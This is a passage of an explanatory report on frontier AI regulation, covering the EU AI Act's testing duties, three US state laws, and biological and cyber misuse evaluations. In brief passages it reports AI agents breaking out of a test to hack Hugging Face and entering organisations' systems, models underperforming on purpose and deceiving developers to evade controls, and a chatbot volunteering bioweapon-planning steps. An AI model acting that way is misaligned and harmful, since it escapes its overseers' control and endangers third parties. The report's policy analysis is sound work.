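The White House presents the voluntary approach as a balance between innovation and security. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Caution also makes technical sense because there is no agreement on how serious a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, must be before a government should step in. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with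 a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

Anthropic nevertheless wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. It has begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Such a scale would be useful under either approach, and a mandatory review would depend on one.

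The main argument for mandatory testing is that a developer with a dangerous model and a tight schedule has the most to gain from declining a test, and the June order lets it decline. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for mandatory standards, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

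Supporters of mandatory checks disagree about who should carry them out. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would instead have the government license independent organisations to assess developers. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested using federally funded research centres, which answers part of Gottheimer's objection because these centres already have secure facilities and work with defence agencies.

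A review before release would also miss some flaws, whoever carried it out. Amazon's researchers found their bypass after government testers had examined Fable 5, and the American AI Security Act would call for another review only after a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act goes further. According to WLRN, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that refuse to comply.

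## The EU's testing duties for the largest AI models

The European Union requires developers to test the largest AI models for dangers to society. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but according to Soares (2026), the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later. The AI Act covers any model its developer puts on the EU market, so it binds American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. The Commission's AI Office supervises them directly.

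### How the Act classifies a model

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition, printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through the many products that other companies build on one model.

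A developer can't measure that in advance, so the Act uses training computation as a first test. Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A computing cluster just large enough to be reportable under that order could pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours at its theoretical maximum speed.

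The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* sets out. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply if the Commission rejects its arguments.

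The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms let a new model match an older one with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which uses computing power but isn't training. And a model can exceed the threshold without being much use to a bioweapons maker or a hacker.

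The threshold's main advantage is that a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it, whereas testing has to wait until the model exists. Because it only creates a presumption, the Commission can correct for models that the threshold wrongly includes or misses. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category should follow the most advanced models of the day, and that its membership may change as society adapts to them.

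These corrections work better for models above the threshold than for those below it. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission and has an incentive to argue that its model is harmless, but the Commission has to find a dangerous smaller model itself, perhaps after people have started using it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. As training runs grow, an unchanged threshold will also cover more models that are well behind the best.

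The testing duties may not cover a specialised biology model. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*. A model trained only on DNA sequences may not meet that definition, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. Lowering the threshold wouldn't change this, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

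### The four duties in Article 55

The first duty in Article 55 is to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". This goes further than the reporting duty in Biden's order, but like the order, Article 55 doesn't set a score that a model must reach. The duty also depends on standard protocols, which testers are still working out for many dangers.

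Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether those risks come from a model's development, sale or use. This wording gives a company reason to consider what a model might do inside its own laboratory, which became important after the incidents of summer 2026.

The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The report must include possible corrective measures. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

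Finally, the developer must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's monitoring. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties.

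### Following the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these briefly worded duties. Independent experts drafted it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, like the EU's separate code on marking AI-generated content.

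Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company that notifies the Commission that its next model will cross the threshold must finish a written framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before releasing the model. In the framework, the company explains how it will assess and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so. It also sets points during development at which it will run quicker tests, and defines tiers of risk, mainly by what the model can do. For each tier, it describes the safeguards it would need.

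The company then identifies the risks it has to study. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each harm could happen.

For each risk, the company combines evaluations of the model with other evidence, such as research papers and data on past incidents. The evaluations can include question sets, red-teaming and experiments that measure uplift. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, because weak testing could make a dangerous model look safe. They must also account for the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose.

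Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite looking early enough. The Code suggests looking through a public call lasting 20 business days, for example. The first exception makes sense for a small update, though it relies on the company's own comparison of the two models. The second is necessary while qualified testers are scarce, but it benefits companies that make little effort to find them. The Code partly offsets this by requiring the company to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

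To make that decision, the company compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin. It may keep developing the model or release it only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment.

The company must give the AI Office a model report containing the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The report is due by the day of release, although a company can sometimes send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so millions of people may already be using it by the time officials conclude that the tests were poor. The American AI Security Act would instead put the government's review before the release.

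After release, the company keeps monitoring the model. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which Article 55 lacks. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### Who signed the Code

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it committed to the testing procedure but not to the transparency and copyright chapters. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

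Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, but it must find its own way to prove compliance. This difference could matter most for external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told Portuguese reporters in November 2026 that developers of very capable models must use external experts to test them, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

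Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it. The explicit commitment to use outside testers, with its two exceptions, is in the Code, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

### The Commission's powers

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four articles that matter for enforcement:

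- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have others do so, and demand the access it needs.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so hiding a bad test result is risky.

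Before issuing an order under Article 93, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect these powers over general-purpose models.

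### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

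On 11 September, after reports of further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself.

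The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (KultureGeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had entered the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the real internet. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, says that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

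The Commission questioned the companies again on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't help much with an incident the developer hasn't noticed.

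The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies, and it had not fined either company.

### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

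Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to deal with the Act's research exemptions, one of which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told Euronews that this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the incidents. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had already examined arguments on both sides of the related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

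The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger if the model was already on the market when the test took place, because the exemption covers only the period before release. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to explain why a general duty to consider development risks overrides a specific exemption for development work. If it loses, the Act would not cover some of the accidents that adversarial testing can cause.

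### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code requires a company to define its risk tiers in measurable terms but lets the company choose the thresholds. One developer could decide that a model is too dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of completing a step towards a biological weapon, while another could decide this only if the model multiplies that chance by five. Both could follow the procedure carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

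*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

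It is reasonable to let developers write the first version, because there is no agreed safe level of uplift and a number fixed in law could soon be out of date. A written threshold also lets officials compare companies, and makes it harder for a company to quietly change its limit when a profitable model crosses it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations. Staff could use it to report such a change.

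The Commission doesn't have to accept a developer's risk limit, because it can test the model under Article 92 and order further safeguards under Article 93. Checking the developer's measurements would only confirm that they were correct. To challenge a limit that is too high, the Commission would have to say how much risk it considers acceptable and defend that figure, possibly in court.

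## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, and these laws also let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, though its main duties start in 2028.

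### What each statute requires

California's SB 53 came first, and the New York and Illinois laws borrow heavily from it. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so developers can't avoid the law by moving computation into those stages. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Small laboratories have to publish much less, even if their models are very capable.

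A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The framework deals with catastrophic risks. To count, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades human control. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

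Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. But New York kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists this rulemaking power among the differences from California's SB 53.

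Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The framework and audit duties begin in 2028, a year after the whistleblower rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The act also creates confidential channels for employees with safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

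| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, for models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
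| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; transparency reports; redacted audit reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No protections in the final act | Protections and confidential channels |
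| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| Sources | GovBuddy; National Law Review | Morrison Foerster; MultiState; Pozza and colleagues | Davis Wright Tremaine; Illinois Senate GOP; Morrison Foerster |

### Publishing a promise, keeping it and letting someone check

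Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" matter most, because a law that required only publication would let a company ignore its own framework. If a framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, a company that skips the test breaks California law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty.

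California's attorney general must learn of a violation before acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois goes further, since its auditor should ask for the test records every year, even if nobody has complained.

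None of the three laws requires a model to pass a test. If a company's framework allows release with extra monitoring after a bad result, the company can release the model, and an auditor would have to confirm that it complied. Penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to follow. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Hochul's amendments then brought the act closer to SB 53, which has no such ban.

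The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A California company could face several penalties at once, but only a large number of violations would bring the total to 3%.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so California relies heavily on employees to report problems. The act protects staff who report a violation of it or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the company probably retaliated, the company must prove that it acted for independent, legitimate reasons, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. But Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection and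 weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about unaudited reports. It accepts that a developer could understate its risks, but argues that the incentive is weak because regulators can use the written record against the developer if its claims prove false. This argument holds for specific claims, such as the date and result of a test, but is much weaker for a statement that the company takes appropriate precautions, which nobody could show to be false.

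### What SB 53 has produced so far

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of the law codifies what large developers already claimed to do, so most of them had some kind of framework before the law required one. Once it did, they could no longer drop their frameworks at will.

In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, reviewed how California should put the law into practice. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify the claims. More than ten months after the law took effect, they still listed basic choices for the state to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They also concluded that California must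 strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or the state office that receives the reports.)

That office is the California Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't compare what a company tells the state with what it publishes. According to Mondaq, the office had not yet released its official reporting system in early 2026 and was giving developers contact details instead.

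The public frameworks are easier to judge, and the best evidence about them is discouraging. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. That figure falls to 30% if developers get credit for naming the general kind of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

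These figures warrant some caution because an AI system did the first round of coding and nobody coded the changes independently of Zhu, although repeat runs by the same system largely agreed with one another. The sample also isn't limited to revisions made under SB 53.

Still, the study exposes a gap in the statute. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework includes a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers couldn't check the list. (Anthropic does publish marked-up comparisons for its main safety policy.) A duty to list every change and keep old versions online would take very little work to meet and would let auditors see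 which promises applied on which date.

The summer's incidents exposed a larger gap. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or bodily injury;
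- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Agents that break into another company's computers can fall outside all four categories. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments restricted some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The narrower wording spares officials many trivial reports, but it also means that a developer can lose control of a model, contain it by luck and not have to report the incident to the state. The EU's AI Office at least had the power to demand documents about the same events.

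Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it. In August 2026, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That amendment would directly address the Hugging Face case.

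### California's verifiers and auditors

Newsom signed two more laws in 2026 that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws help create a supply of qualified assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire them.

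Newsom proposed that obligation on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) sets out his recommendations. The state would write baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a model shut down immediately in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. If the baseline standards limited dangerous capabilities, California would have something close to a pass mark.

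As under the White House Accord, developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors, and a firm that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that SB 315 makes developers publish a redacted audit report and send copies to the state. Developers must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Publication should help a little, because officials could compare auditors and notice one who never finds anything wrong. A registry like California's would help more if the state removed bad auditors from it.

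The lack of shared standards is a harder problem. An AI auditor in Illinois will check a developer largely against a framework the developer wrote, whereas a financial auditor applies accounting rules shared across companies. If the developer promises biological testing "where appropriate" in its framework, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

Whether an audit catches a skipped test also depends on which releases the auditor can examine. Suppose a developer releases 12 models or major updates in a year and skips a promised test for one of them. An auditor who examines four of the 12 at random has a one-in-three chance of catching the omission, but the chance could be zero if the developer picks the four.

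### Whether one federal rule should replace state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, but a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed there in 2025. In a November 2026 overview, the lawyer Jonathan Tam wrote that several bipartisan bills would impose binding duties on frontier developers, but none had become law. The White House is seeking to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The White House Accord is of little use in showing such a conflict because it is voluntary.

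The best argument for a national rule is that developers usually train one model for the whole country, so a state that regulates training affects people who cannot vote there. The Civitas Institute, which opposes such state laws, warns that one state's mistake could deprive all Americans of useful innovations. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. California legislators accepted a version of this argument within their own state. SB 53 overrides rules that cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

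The differences between the three laws are fairly minor so far. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A developer could satisfy most of their requirements by following the strictest version of each rule, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours and paying for an annual audit. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that. New York's new office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. Newsom's proposals would considerably strengthen the case for a national rule, because a California shutdown order could interrupt a service used in every state.

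Supporters of state action reply that there is no federal law to defer to. When Newsom signed SB 53, he defended California's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. He has since also called for national regulation, and OpenAI has suggested that state laws could become the basis for it. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules.

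Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a federal law would set a minimum or a maximum. A federal minimum based on SB 53 would require developers nationwide to publish and follow a framework, and Illinois could still require audits. If Congress made the same text a maximum, it would end the Illinois audit requirement, possibly before the first audit takes place.

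## Tests of AI models for biological and cyber misuse

European and American laws on frontier models largely let developers choose which tests to run. Developers and outside testers mostly use four designs. Question benchmarks measure what a model knows. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, and it is the only design that directly measures uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what people can do. A safeguard test measures how often a model's protections stop a harmful request.

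### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52% and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

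Benchmarks are quick to run, and testers can ask every new model the same questions. But experts wrote the questions, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it without its usual safeguards, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. Testers can learn more by giving the model real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack on it. Irregular withheld the details because some of the flaws it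 found might still be present in systems in use.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the answers should not be in the training data. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. With only 21 results, the test covers very little of biology. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data, because the tidy images in scientific papers can hide the ambiguity of everyday work.

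Developers often publish too little about their benchmarks for anyone to compare them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked several reports against reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

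### Expert red-teaming

An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to look for weaknesses in a chatbot before its release. He told the New York Times that the chatbot helped him plan a hypothetical biological attack and volunteered steps he hadn't thought to ask about. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the company then added safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient.

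Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* reports the industry's reply. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI said this kind of expert testing did not show a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to cause harm.

Relman can recognise a dangerous answer that a novice or an automated grader would miss, and he can ask better follow-up questions. But his knowledge also makes it hard to tell how much of the danger came from the chatbot, and his test had no comparison group.

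Expert probing can, however, help testers judge who might benefit from a model. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours talking with GPT-5.5. They found that it usually withheld practical details but discussed concepts freely, and sometimes refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding reason for a request. They concluded that this probably limited how much the model could help novices, but that it could still give experienced scientists useful direction. A benchmark score would not have shown that difference, although other biologists might have judged it differently.

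### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Everyone could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 could not use any chatbots.

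For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. They had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a stand-in virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

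The main endpoint was completing the three middle tasks (cells, DNA and virus). In the chatbot group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The ratio implies that chatbots made people slightly less successful, but the interval is so wide that the result is also compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the chatbot group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.18, implying that chatbots helped.

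The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish, many more than did. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

The chatbot group did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks.

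Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a result on the main endpoint. It suggests that these chatbots gave novices a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for tasks of this kind.

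The trial also gives reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of uplift. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants had access to o3, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Watching someone handle cells may be more useful to a beginner than reading a correct description.

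The trial doesn't cover the whole path to a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials. They also had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for help, so a more skilled user might have got more from the same models.

### A second reading of the transcripts

A common explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the chatbot group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before doing any laboratory work. Participants could make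 this choice entirely on a computer.

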